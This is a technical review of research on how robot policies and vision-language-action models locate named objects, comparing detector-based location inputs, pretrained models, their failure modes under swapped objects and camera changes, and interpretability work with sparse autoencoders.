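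Negation was much harder for the agent. It learned to find named objects and, for some of them, to follow negated instructions such as "not a box". The test used "not" with objects whose names it knew only from positive instructions. After practising negation with 6 words, the agent was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two objects. It reached 60% with 40 words and 78% with 100. Hill and colleagues suspect that an agent with few examples learns "not a box" as a list of the other objects it has practised negating, instead of as the opposite of "a box". Such lists become less useful as the number of words grows, but the agent did not learn a fully general rule even with 100. The relational networks that Chaplot, Lee and colleagues added to their agent build in more of that rule.

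These results weaken the case for using separate channels to achieve recombination. An ordinary network can combine "red" with "ball", or "put" with "pencil", if its training is varied enough and its input is a first-person view. Learning an object's name in a lifting task and then using it in a placing task even resembles cross-task transfer, although both tasks involve following instructions rather than answering questions.

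But Hill and colleagues never gave the agent a word that was missing from training, and they say their experiments do not cover learning new things quickly. The vector for such a word would be untrained, and no part of the network would connect it to anything in the image. Varied training does not solve this problem, but Chaplot, Lee and colleagues could get around it by attaching a detector for "pillar" to an agent that had never been told what a pillar was.

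## Robots given the object's location as a separate input

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues assumed that someone could supply detectors for "red" and "pillar". Vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures how words and images correspond, now provide such detectors for many everyday objects. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and any phrase, and marks where the phrase applies. Several groups have used one with a robot arm, passing its output to the policy as a separate input, much as the Dual-Attention agent passes on its attention map.

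Most of these policies learn by imitating people who steer the arm by remote control. The results therefore show whether receiving an object's location separately lets a policy handle objects it has never practised on, but not whether an agent could learn to use that input from rewards. Only two of the projects described here attempted learning from rewards.

### One marked pixel

*Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Stone, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MOO, an early system of this kind. Given the instruction "pick stuffed toy whale", MOO separates the verb from the object's name. An open-vocabulary detector, OWL-ViT, uses the name to draw a box around the whale in the first camera image. MOO then adds an extra channel to the camera image, with a 1 at the centre of the box and 0 everywhere else. If the instruction names a second object, as in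 "move X near Y", the centre of that object's box is marked with 0.5. The policy receives the images, the extra channel and the verb, but not the object's name.

Unlike the Dual-Attention agent's policy, this one also receives the whole image. A single pixel can't show how to grip an object, and the policy also uses the image to avoid other objects. But with the image, the policy may act differently depending on how an object looks, so marking the object correctly no longer guarantees that the robot will handle a whale as well as it handles a banana.

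The demonstrations covered 106 objects, 90 of which appeared only in picking tasks. Stone and colleagues tested the robot on 49 of these and on 47 new objects, in 1,472 trials. The largest version of the policy, with 111 million parameters, picked up objects from the demonstrations 98% of the time and new ones 79%. RT-1, the policy MOO builds on, receives the full instruction instead of a marked pixel and did much worse on new objects.

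Stone and colleagues also retrained MOO on less data:

| Training objects | Demonstrations per object | Picking practised objects | Picking new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | all | 98% | 79% |
| 53 | all | 92% | 75% |
| 16 | all | 88% | 19% |
| 106 | half | 46% | 38% |
| 106 | a tenth | 23% | 0% |

With only 16 training objects, success fell by 10 points on objects seen in training and by 60 on new ones. The detector was the same in every row, so the loss must have come from the policy. Training may have covered too few grips, or the policy may have learned to rely on the marked pixel only when it lay on a familiar object. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but later work has tested both.

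### A heatmap for "where" and a vector for "what"

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the object from the skill more strictly. Its vision-language-action model, w²VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. Each command pairs an object with a skill, such as "banana" with "rotate 90°". For a longer request, such as clearing a table, another vision-language model first writes a list of these pairs.

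To find the object, w²VLA uses a frozen vision-language model, MetaCLIP2. This model converts each patch p of the image into a list of numbers v(p), and the object's name into a list e of the same length. The dot product of the two is high where the patch matches the name. A softmax turns these similarities into a heatmap:

m(p) = exp(v(p) · e / 0.05) / Σ_q exp(v(q) · e / 0.05)

This has the same form as the Dual-Attention agent's map, but dividing by 0.05 makes it much sharper. A patch whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, and one whose similarity is 0.3 higher gets about 400 times the weight.

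The frozen model also in effect computes a new channel for any phrase it receives, rather than using a fixed list. It combines the words in "white mug" itself, whereas the Dual-Attention agent combines words by adding channels together.

The policy encodes each of the last eight readings of the arm's position as a vector h. It first combines these vectors with general image features from a second frozen network. Next, a small network compresses the heatmap into a vector that scales and shifts each h, as FiLM does with image channels. A vector computed from the skill's name then scales and shifts each h again, and the final layers output the arm's next movements.

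### Rotating a banana after practising on a carrot

Tsagkas and colleagues tested whether a skill transfers from one object to another. In one of four scenarios, the training data contained 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot and 16 of moving a banana back five centimetres. The robot then had to rotate the banana and move the carrot back. Each attempt earned one point for approaching the right object, one for performing the right skill and one for completing the task.

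They compared w²VLA with two other vision-language-action models. π0.5 has a vision-language model with three billion parameters and has already learned from large collections of robot data. OTTER is small and uses the same frozen MetaCLIP2 model, but it feeds image features, text and arm positions into its policy as one combined sequence. The table shows average scores over the four scenarios:

| Policy | Practised pairs | Swapped pairs |
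|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |

These scores are shares of the available points, not success rates. A robot that always goes to the right object but repeats the skill it practised on that object scores 33%, so π0.5 and OTTER transferred almost no skills between objects. In most attempts, they went to the right object and repeated the practised skill, for example moving the banana back when told to rotate it.

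The test is deliberately hard. In training, each object always appeared with the same skill, so the demonstrations gave no way to tell whether the word "rotate" or the sight of a carrot called for a rotation. Hill and colleagues' agent, which had no separate inputs, could lift objects it had only practised finding, but it had practised lifting many others. OTTER's designers had earlier reported that their system transferred skills to new objects, and Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this to training each skill on several objects. Separate inputs may therefore matter most when demonstrations are few and repetitive.

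### Making the policy depend on the location

Separate inputs were not enough by themselves. During training, Tsagkas and colleagues also blanked out the general image features half of the time, so that the policy could not always recognise the object by sight. They tested the effect in a scenario with corn, an eggplant, a plate and a bowl:

| Version of w²VLA | Practised pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
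| Heatmap and skill vector only | 66.7% | 52.8% |
| With image features, never blanked | 100% | 58.3% |
| With image features, blanked half of the time | 100% | 94.4% |
| The same, but with the skill added before the location | 100% | 55.6% |

The second row resembles the hypothetical agent with a perfect set of word channels and an unlabelled route around them. The policy had the heatmap but could also infer the skill from the object's appearance, and often did. Blanking made this shortcut unreliable. π0.5 and OTTER trained without blanking, so part of w²VLA's lead may come from blanking rather than its architecture. But even without blanking, w²VLA scored 58.3%, against 27.8% for π0.5 and 25.0% for OTTER in the same scenario.

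The effect of the order is harder to explain. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that if the skill comes first, the image features can trigger the wrong movement before the policy has located the target, but they did not test this. The main comparison used twelve attempts per policy for the swapped pairs in each scenario. If the ablation used the same number, a few unlucky attempts would noticeably change these figures.

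Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in another system in *Point What You Mean*. They drew a box around the target in the first camera image and gave this picture to π0.5 along with a short instruction such as "pick up". During training, they pasted pieces of unrelated photographs over part of the object inside the box. The robot picked up unfamiliar objects 92.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a version that relied on a written description. Without the pasted pieces, the version with boxes succeeded only 60% of the time.

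In *DeicticVLA*, Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy depends on its location input. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with an extra mask that marks the target and its destination, and gave it the fixed instruction "follow visual instruction". In familiar simulated scenes, one version succeeded 95% of the time. When they removed the mask, it still succeeded 62% of the time, although neither the text nor the image now indicated what to do. The policy had evidently learned which task went with which arrangement of objects.

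In rearranged scenes, the mask raised this version's success by 25 points if the policy had first learned the tasks from ordinary instructions, but by only 8 points if it had trained on all kinds of instruction from the start. A policy can therefore receive a correct mask and make little use of it.

### Points, boxes and masks

The object's location can also be marked on the camera image itself. Yanagida and colleagues compared separate masks with drawing a red box around the target and with fading everything else to grey. The red box and the best separate mask were about equally useful when the objects in a scene were different from one another, but the box was clearly better when the robot had to choose among eight identical bowls.

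Other comparisons suggest that the marker should show how large the object is. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical policies with three kinds of instruction. On four real-world tasks, scores combining task progress and speed ranged from 40% to 63% with text, 57% to 85% with a point and 88% to 95% with a box. They explain that a box, unlike a point, helps the robot decide how wide to open its gripper.

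In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), tinting the exact outline of the object worked better than drawing a box, by 28 to 36 points in the harder test. Yu and colleagues instead found that boxes worked better than masks, but their mask deleted everything outside the target region, while the tint left the surroundings visible. A policy apparently needs to see the surroundings as well as the target, which the attention map in the Doom room does not allow.

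### Objects that need a different grip

The argument for easy addition depends on new objects requiring no new behaviour. Two reinforcement learning projects tested agents where this is nearly true. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a mask of the target as an extra image channel and updated it at every time step. The agents learned to reach for objects with two types of robot arm, and reached both objects from training and new ones 99% of the time.

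The mask can also supply the reward. As a camera on the arm approaches the target, the mask covers a larger fraction a of the image, so Shahriar and colleagues define the reward

R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10a)) − 1

The reward is 0.24 when the mask covers 5% of the image and 0.76 when it covers 20%, so the agent doesn't need to measure its distance from the target. But if the detector marks the wrong object, the agent also earns its reward for approaching that object.

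In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) report that a simulated arm given perfect masks succeeded 89% of the time with practised objects and 90% with new ones. When it was given a picture of the target instead of a mask, the rates were 62% and 28%. An attempt in this test counted as a success as soon as one side of the gripper touched the object, although the paper calls the task grasping. Both projects therefore resemble the Doom room, where the agent only has to touch the object, and in both the mask made new objects as easy as familiar ones.

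Differences between objects matter more in real grasping. Tsagkas and colleagues replaced the corn and the eggplant with twelve other objects, including a lemon, a sponge and a soda can, and made one attempt with each. The robot performed the right skill every time and almost always chose the right object, but it completed the task less often, by 16.7 percentage points, or about two attempts in twelve. They attribute every failure to a shape that required a different movement, and give the example of a robot that has learned to pick up a bottle and must pick up a mug.

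Stone and colleagues had predicted this limit for MOO, expecting the robot to struggle with shapes and sizes very different from those in training even when the detector found the object. Wu and colleagues' results support this. They trained 20 policies on different sets of eight objects for each of two tasks. Training on more varied shapes markedly improved performance on new objects when the task was throwing away rubbish, where shapes vary widely, but helped much less when it was fetching drinks, where shapes are similar.

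Practising on more objects also helped. Each doubling, from one object up to 16, cut the gap to a perfect score by roughly 40%. A robot given the object's location therefore needs to practise on fewer objects, but those objects still have to cover the main types of shape.

This may also explain the best result for unfamiliar objects. In Yanagida and colleagues' real-world test, the robot sorted soft toys into baskets. With toys from new categories, it succeeded in all twelve attempts when a person clicked on the toy and the basket, but in only two when given a written instruction. A policy trained only on written instructions succeeded in four. The new toys were a bear, a monkey, a crocodile, a mouse and three vegetables, but all were stuffed, like the ten other toys the robot had practised on, so it could probably grip them all in much the same way.

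Other systems try to adapt the movement itself. The policy in *FOCI Policy* (2026) predicts how two objects should move relative to each other, such as a mug and the thing it goes on. It works for unfamiliar objects of the same category if their shapes are similar. The policy in *MatchingPolicy* (2026) uses correspondences between a new object and the one in a demonstration. After one demonstration of putting a lid on a pot, it put a lid on a teapot.

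*Building Explicit World Model for Zero-Shot Open-World Object Manipulation* (Li, Chen and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses no demonstrations of the task. Its system proposes grips with a network trained on many real grasps, builds a 3D model of each object, tests different placements in a physics simulator and uses a vision-language model to choose the outcome that fits the instruction. This can produce a movement that nobody has demonstrated, but it depends on an accurate 3D model. When the gripper was empty, the system aligned its model with the real object in 10 of 11 trials for a mug but only 2 of 5 for a foam container. The system also handles only rigid objects.

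### When the name does not lead to the object

An open-vocabulary detector accepts any phrase but works better with some phrases than others. For MOO, Stone and colleagues wrote a description of each object by hand, such as "blue soda can" for a Pepsi can and "large pink cooking spoon" for an egg separator. Blackberry, pineapple and watermelon water were all described as "clear plastic bottle with white cap", so the detector could not have told them apart in the same scene. Adding an object to MOO takes no further training, but someone may have to find a description that works with the detector.

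Detectors have improved since then. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that outlines the objects matching a short phrase or an example image. Wording can still matter. In *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026), small edits to some category names noticeably worsened the results of a system built on this model.

Some distinctions also depend on knowledge that no general detector has. Wu and colleagues found that general detectors had trouble with brands of drink, so they trained their own, using a handheld device with a laser pointer to label the training videos. *Cue the Flow* (2026) tests policies with names such as "bag with order number 1", which identify an object only within one delivery. In these tests, π0.5 moved without a clear target. The policy from *VP-VLA* (2026), which receives a crosshair on the target and a box around the destination, wavered between objects or went to the wrong one.

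w²VLA failed completely at finding some simulated objects. Tsagkas and colleagues tried it on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks in which "cream cheese" is a plain blue box. Over ten tasks about picking up named objects, the peak of the heatmap was on the target in none of 3,775 time steps. They had to replace the heatmaps with the objects' true positions from the simulator, after which w²VLA succeeded 99.8% of the time on these tasks.

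OTTER uses the same frozen model and succeeded 98.8% of the time without the true positions. Its policy could learn from the demonstrations what to do when the instruction mentioned cream cheese, even though the object did not look like cream cheese. w²VLA's policy receives the name only as a heatmap, so it can't learn such an exception. This limitation results directly from separating the name from the policy, which then treats all names alike, including those the detector gets wrong.

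Descriptions that refer to other objects are also a problem. To express the LIBERO tasks as pairs, Tsagkas and colleagues put phrases such as "pick up next to the ramekin and place on the plate" into the skill. A new landmark would then count as a new skill, and the policy might need demonstrations of that skill. In the Doom room, by contrast, the learned network for "left of" could be applied to a new object immediately.

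### Detectors that make mistakes

Wang and colleagues tested an agent that had trained with perfect masks by giving it masks from a real detector, Grounding DINO. With new objects, the agent succeeded 82% of the time when the target was alone on the table, 79% with one other object and 67% with two. With more objects on the table, the detector had more chances to mark the wrong one.

The agent succeeded only 21% of the time on practised objects when trained with the detector's own masks, compared with 90% when trained with perfect masks. Stone and colleagues trained MOO's policy on its detector's real output so that it would learn to cope with errors. This may work better for imitation than for learning by trial and error. A human demonstrator reaches for the right object even when the mask is wrong, so an imitating policy still receives a correct example. An agent that learns by trial and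 error and follows a wrong mask just fails to earn the reward for the right object.

MOO learned to tolerate some error in the marked pixel's position. In a small test with five tasks, it succeeded in all five when the pixel was at the centre of the object, and in three when the pixel was more than five centimetres from it. It sometimes reached for the wrong spot first and then corrected itself.

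Wu and colleagues made the policy more robust to missing boxes by also giving it the first image, with its box, throughout the task. When they deleted 60% of the later boxes, the score fell from 90.5% to 80.8%. Without the first image, the same deletion lowered the score from 89.4% to 25.7%. Keeping the first image protects against a detector that loses the object midway, but not against one that chooses the wrong object at the start.

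### When the camera moves

LIBERO-Plus alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways to test how robust a policy is. Tsagkas and colleagues again gave w²VLA the objects' true positions:

| Change | w²VLA, true positions | π0.5 | OTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 96.9% | 77.2% |
| Camera position | 9.8% | 72.0% | 49.1% |
| Arm's starting position | 59.9% | 76.6% | 47.6% |
| Arrangement of objects | 67.3% | 86.0% | 52.3% |
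| Wording | 88.6% | 86.5% | 20.6% |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 96.1% | 70.8% |
| Background | 87.5% | 95.2% | 68.6% |
| Image noise | 88.1% | 86.7% | 60.4% |
| Total with changes | 69.7% | 84.6% | 51.4% |

w²VLA lost less than two points when the lighting, background or image noise changed, as one would expect of a policy that relies on a heatmap. The constant score for wording has a simpler explanation: a separate model converts every rewording into the same object and skill before the policy receives it.

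Moving the camera lowered w²VLA's performance by 78.8 points. The policy had learned which arm movement goes with each position in the heatmap, and this relationship holds for only one camera position. After the camera moves, the heatmap still marks the right object, but the arm goes to the wrong place. OTTER uses the same frozen model and kept much more of its performance, so the problem is using a flat heatmap as the guide.

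w²VLA also did worse when the objects were in new places, even though it was given their correct locations. It lost 21 points, about twice as many as π0.5, because it had not been trained on enough different routes to the objects.

π0.5 has about 60 times as many parameters as w²VLA and far more robot training, so these totals do not isolate the effect of separate inputs. They do show that a separate location input is no substitute for broad experience. Leaving out the camera test, π0.5 still averaged 87.9% and w²VLA 78.1%, even though only w²VLA received the true positions.

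Tsagkas and colleagues propose locating objects in three dimensions relative to the robot's base, so that the location would stay the same when the camera moves. Blukis and colleagues' drone did something similar in 2020 by projecting each object onto an overhead map. A robot arm would need depth measurements and a calibrated camera to locate objects this way, while w²VLA and MOO need neither.

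## Robot models without built-in concept channels

π0.5 has neither a heatmap nor a channel for each word, yet it coped with most changes to the LIBERO tasks better than w²VLA did. The vision-language model it is built on has already learned many words from web data. If this knowledge carries over to controlling a robot, a new object needs only its name, and nobody has to build a detector or a channel for it.

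### The case for relying on pretraining

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vision-language-action model told to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The model can identify Taylor Swift using what it learned from web data and combine this with a movement it learned from robot data, so no demonstration has to mention her.

Such a model also avoids several problems of the Dual-Attention agent. It processes the whole instruction, so designers don't have to choose whether to add or multiply the scores for "red" and "pillar", or specify which word "not" applies to. Captions cover many kinds of object, so in principle the model can learn that a tall lamp is shorter than a tall pillar. It has no detector whose scale must match that of the older channels.

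Robot training could erase the knowledge a model gained from the web, because the model then has to output only actions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for this knowledge in individual neurons of π0. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed vector to the network's activity. They listed the 30 words that this vector makes most probable and checked whether at least four had something in common. Such patterns were about as common after robot training as before, and fewer than a quarter of the neurons had switched to representing actions. A robot model thus seems to keep many concepts from the web, although this doesn't show that it uses them to find objects.

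### Results with unseen objects

Ye and colleagues report some of the strongest results on unseen objects. Their system, DreamZero, is a world action model, which starts from a network that generates video. Given an instruction and recent camera images, it predicts the next stretch of video together with the movements that would produce it. They trained it on about 500 hours of remote-controlled work by a two-armed robot, then tested it in new places with new objects. For comparison, they trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on the same data. They also ran a separate comparison on a single-armed robot. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks:

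| Test | DreamZero | Best vision-language-action model with earlier robot training | The same models without earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks, two-armed robot | 62.2% | 27.4% | near 0% |
| New tasks, two-armed robot | 39.5% | 16.3% | under 1% |
| New tasks, single arm | 49% | 33% | – |

The last column shows that web knowledge achieves little without enough robot experience. The models in that column had learned from the same kind of captioned pictures and sometimes reached towards the correct object, but they couldn't handle it. DreamZero's lead suggests that networks learn something about movement from video that they don't learn from captioned pictures. The places and the objects were both new, so these scores do not show how much of the difficulty came from the objects.

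Handling matters less if a robot only has to drive up to an object, as in the Doom room. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) trained four vision-language-action models and one simpler policy to drive to ten named objects in simulation. All five policies had difficulty when given objects missing from this training, such as a sofa, and all failed a test of general knowledge with goals such as Finland's flag.

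GR00T N1.6 stayed above roughly 70% when the scene, the camera or the starting position changed, so poor driving did not cause its failures with new objects. It could also follow "the object to sit on" as a description of a chair it had been trained to drive to. The model had evidently kept some knowledge of words, but this helped more with new names for old targets than with new targets. Most of these models' earlier robot training used robot arms, and more navigation data might narrow the gap.

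Giving a pretrained model the object's location still helps, as Yu and colleagues found when they drew a box around the target for π0.5.

There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. Kowshik and colleagues' pretrained policy improved greatly after a few hours of practice, but it was tested on the same task it had practiced, so the result provides little evidence about unseen objects.

### Instructions that retrieve a practised movement

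A robot that fails with a new instruction may be clumsy, or it may be competently doing a different task. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* by changing familiar LIBERO tasks. Some changes, such as rewording the instruction, left the correct movement the same. Others required a new movement, for example because two objects had swapped places or the instruction named a different object. The changes that required a new movement lowered the success of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by at least 42 points, much more than the others did.

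Chen and colleagues then ran 381 targeted tests on π0.5. In 69% of them, the model followed a movement from its demonstrations, usually the one for the original task but sometimes one from another task or a mix of two tasks. For example, when asked to put a plate on the cabinet, it could neatly put the bowl there instead. It did what the changed task required, or nearly did, in 27% of tests and moved incoherently in 4%. GR00T N1.7 followed demonstrated movements in 73% of the same tests.

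The 69% includes tests where the demonstrated movement could still be correct, such as those that shifted the target by only 10 centimetres. Without these, the share is 87% of 291 tests. People assigned the labels by watching the robot, and a second person who labelled 117 of the tests mostly agreed.

π0.5 was not repeating its movements blindly, because the arm followed a target that had moved by 10 centimetres. In nine tests, the researchers both swapped two objects and shifted them. Each time, the arm followed the object that now occupied the target's old place. It used vision to aim, but aimed at the wrong thing.

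The demonstrations allow this because each instruction usually goes with one narrow set of movements. Let s be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Chen and colleagues compare two policies:

π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))) and π(a | k(ℓ))

The policy on the left identifies what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), and uses g to find it in the scene. The policy on the right finds the most similar instruction in the demonstrations, k(ℓ), and repeats the movement paired with it. If the bowl is always in nearly the same place, both policies fit the demonstrations, so training doesn't favor the one that locates the bowl. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. With anywhere from a quarter to all of the original data, success after a swap or a new request stayed at least 34 points below normal.

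A reward for reaching the right object would distinguish the two policies only if the objects also moved during practice, because both policies would earn the same reward in scenes arranged as in the demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by training on pairs of scenes where the same instruction requires different movements. With 400 demonstrations on a real robot arm, this raised success at unseen positions from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts. In simulation, success after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. The two scenes in each pair must also look different. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks then fell from 94% to 24%.

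As in Hill and colleagues' experiments, more varied training provided much of the benefit a designer might want from a separate input. But the robot learned to find familiar objects in new places, which is easier than finding objects it has never practised on.

### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked whether these models fail to locate the object or locate it and go elsewhere. They tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the requested object had swapped places with another, five of the models almost always went to its old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

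To find out why the arm went to the old place, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place for the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training. The object's name affected where these three models moved the arm, but they linked the name to a position from training instead of finding the object in the image.

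π0.5 nevertheless detected where the object was. Zhang and colleagues measured its attention, the weights that determine how much one part of the network draws on another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. The attention of π0 and π0-FAST did not follow the bottle.

Instructions influence π0.5's movements by two routes. The part that processes the image can read the instruction and pass on information about the named object, and the part that produces actions can also read the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time. For this test they stopped counting attempts where the object's new position was also a practised place for another task, which lowered the normal result to 29 of 200:

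| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

The image route was therefore guiding the arm to the object, while the direct route was directing it to the object's old position. In the original scenes, where both routes point to the same place, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route.

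MOO and w²VLA have no direct route from an object's name to the arm, because their policies never receive the name. Zhang and colleagues created a similar separation in π0.5 without retraining it. π0.5 produces a movement by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it. If v is the normal adjustment, v_g the part that depends on the image route and v_d the part that depends on the direct route, their method uses

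v + a v_g − v_d

where a sets how much to strengthen the image route. In a larger test with swapped objects, this raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. The model still failed more often than not, so a shortcut through the instruction was only part of the problem.

### Training without instructions

If every scene in a dataset goes with a single task, a model can learn without reading instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with conditional mutual information. For an instruction ℓ, an action a and an image v,

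I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If the image reveals the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and the instruction provides no further information about the action. If ten tasks are equally common in the same scene, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a model needs the instruction to determine which task to do.

Lian and colleagues tested how well a model performs when trained without any instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model with instructions. It also came close to the model with instructions on three of LIBERO's four task sets. On the fourth, called Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time instead of 97.4%, which is almost exactly the 10% expected from guessing the task.

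The researchers also trained on two large collections of real robot data. The model's error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The paper calls these errors comparable, although 0.13 is over 60% higher. In an unfamiliar simulator, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, whereas a comparable model with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time, so that model had learned something useful from the instructions. The experiments show that models can fit many datasets fairly well without language, but not that a model given instructions will ignore them.

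### Where the diagnoses disagree

Lian and colleagues emphasise models that follow the scene, and Chen and colleagues emphasise models that follow the instruction to a remembered movement. Zhang and colleagues found both, depending on the model. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, argue that vision dominates and that language matters mainly when the scene leaves the task unclear. They removed the instruction from models that had been trained with it. Their results differ from those of Lian and colleagues' model, which never had instructions:

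| LIBERO task set | Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions | π0.5, instruction removed for the test | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 31.6% | 96% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 55.0% | 58% |
| Long | 86.0% | 56.6% | – |
| Goal | 9.8% | 5.8% | 12% |

With instructions, all three models succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. The Object row shows that models don't always rely on the scene, even when it contains enough information to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT evidently did, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that this model follows the scene. π0.5 depended much more on the instruction.

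SmolVLA is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues found that it follows the scene rather than a changed instruction, but Grant and colleagues found that it failed all 500 attempts on the Object tasks with an empty instruction. Both could be true if the model needs text resembling a normal instruction but the content of that text has little effect on its actions. The two groups may also have used differently trained versions. In either case, changing an instruction and removing it are different tests, so a model can pass one and fail the other.

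Studies also disagree about whether the models remember fixed positions. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot was attempting another. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. On a real robot, they also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts. They conclude that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates, whereas Chen and colleagues saw the arm follow a target that had moved by 10 centimetres.

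The difference probably comes from where Grant and colleagues inserted the activity. They overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action-producing part at every time step. The network has presumably computed most of the movement by then. Without the insertion, the real robot went to the displaced object. The experiment shows that late layers encode a movement towards particular coordinates, but earlier layers could still use vision to choose those coordinates.

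Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Pretraining on ordinary language had not taught π0.5 to follow "not", a concept that Chaplot, Lee and colleagues had to build into their agent as a separate network.

### Looking for concept features

A model without designed channels may still have a separate direction in its activity for each concept. Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe a standard version. Let x be the list of d numbers that a layer of the robot model produces at one image patch, word or action. The autoencoder has m features, with m larger than d, and each feature i has a direction uᵢ of length 1. It computes a strength αᵢ ≥ 0 for each feature and reconstructs x as

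x̂ = b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

where b is a constant list. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of features, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Suppose that seeing something red adds (2.12, 2.12) to a layer with two units. An autoencoder with one direction for each unit uses two features of strength 2.12, so the penalty is 4.24λ. With a single direction at 45 degrees, it uses one feature of strength 3, so the penalty is 3λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single direction. An autoencoder can therefore find a concept that no single unit represents, provided that most concepts are absent most of the time.

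The autoencoder's features come without names. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), people examine a sample of features and a classifier then sorts the rest. Ahmed and colleagues instead use a fixed rule. They start with a list of concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper will close next". They name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the name must then pass the same test on new episodes. In OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, some names also held on a task the researchers had excluded from the whole procedure. No individual neuron in OpenVLA passed the test for any concept.

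This contradicts earlier work by Swann and colleagues, who concluded that most features in robot models are memorised and respond only to a few episodes or scenes. They classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low shares to averaging the activity for a whole camera frame before training the autoencoder, which blends the object, the words and the coming action. Ahmed and colleagues' own results show that some features are general, but not that most are, because they name only features that match a concept on their list.

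Most of Ahmed and colleagues' concepts describe movements and stages of a task, but there is also evidence of features for objects. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the method by giving each feature several numbers instead of one, so that a feature can represent variants of a concept. One feature in π0.5 responds to containers in both the camera images and the words of the instruction. Another model, MolmoAct2, has features for markers, for fruit and vegetables, and for how far the gripper is open. The method computes features at each image patch, so the container feature produces a map of where containers are, much like a channel in the Dual-Attention agent.

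### Amplifying and removing features

Changing a feature tests the strong form of interpretability. In the most successful test on objects, from the same work on multi-dimensional features, the robot received instructions such as "pick up the apple and put it in the basket", and the researchers replaced the features at the word "apple" with those for "banana". They tested three pairs of objects, swapping in both directions, with 60 trials in total. The robot went for the substituted object every time and put it in the basket in 93.3% of trials. With ordinary sparse autoencoder features, the rates were 88.3% and 75.0%. The edits changed only two or three features on average, so the network represents an object's identity compactly. For controlling the robot, however, the edits achieve little more than writing "banana" in the instruction.

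Movement features can also change how a robot moves, though not always as their names suggest. When Ahmed and colleagues held a feature at a high value in OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named way at 92% or more of time steps for twelve of fourteen motion concepts, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Amplifying the feature for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%, even though the feature reliably predicted what the robot was about to do.

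Häon and colleagues changed a robot arm's movements without an autoencoder by activating groups of OpenVLA neurons whose top words were about speed. The arm moved on average 28% farther with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, although the robot's training had included no explanation of what these words mean for an arm.

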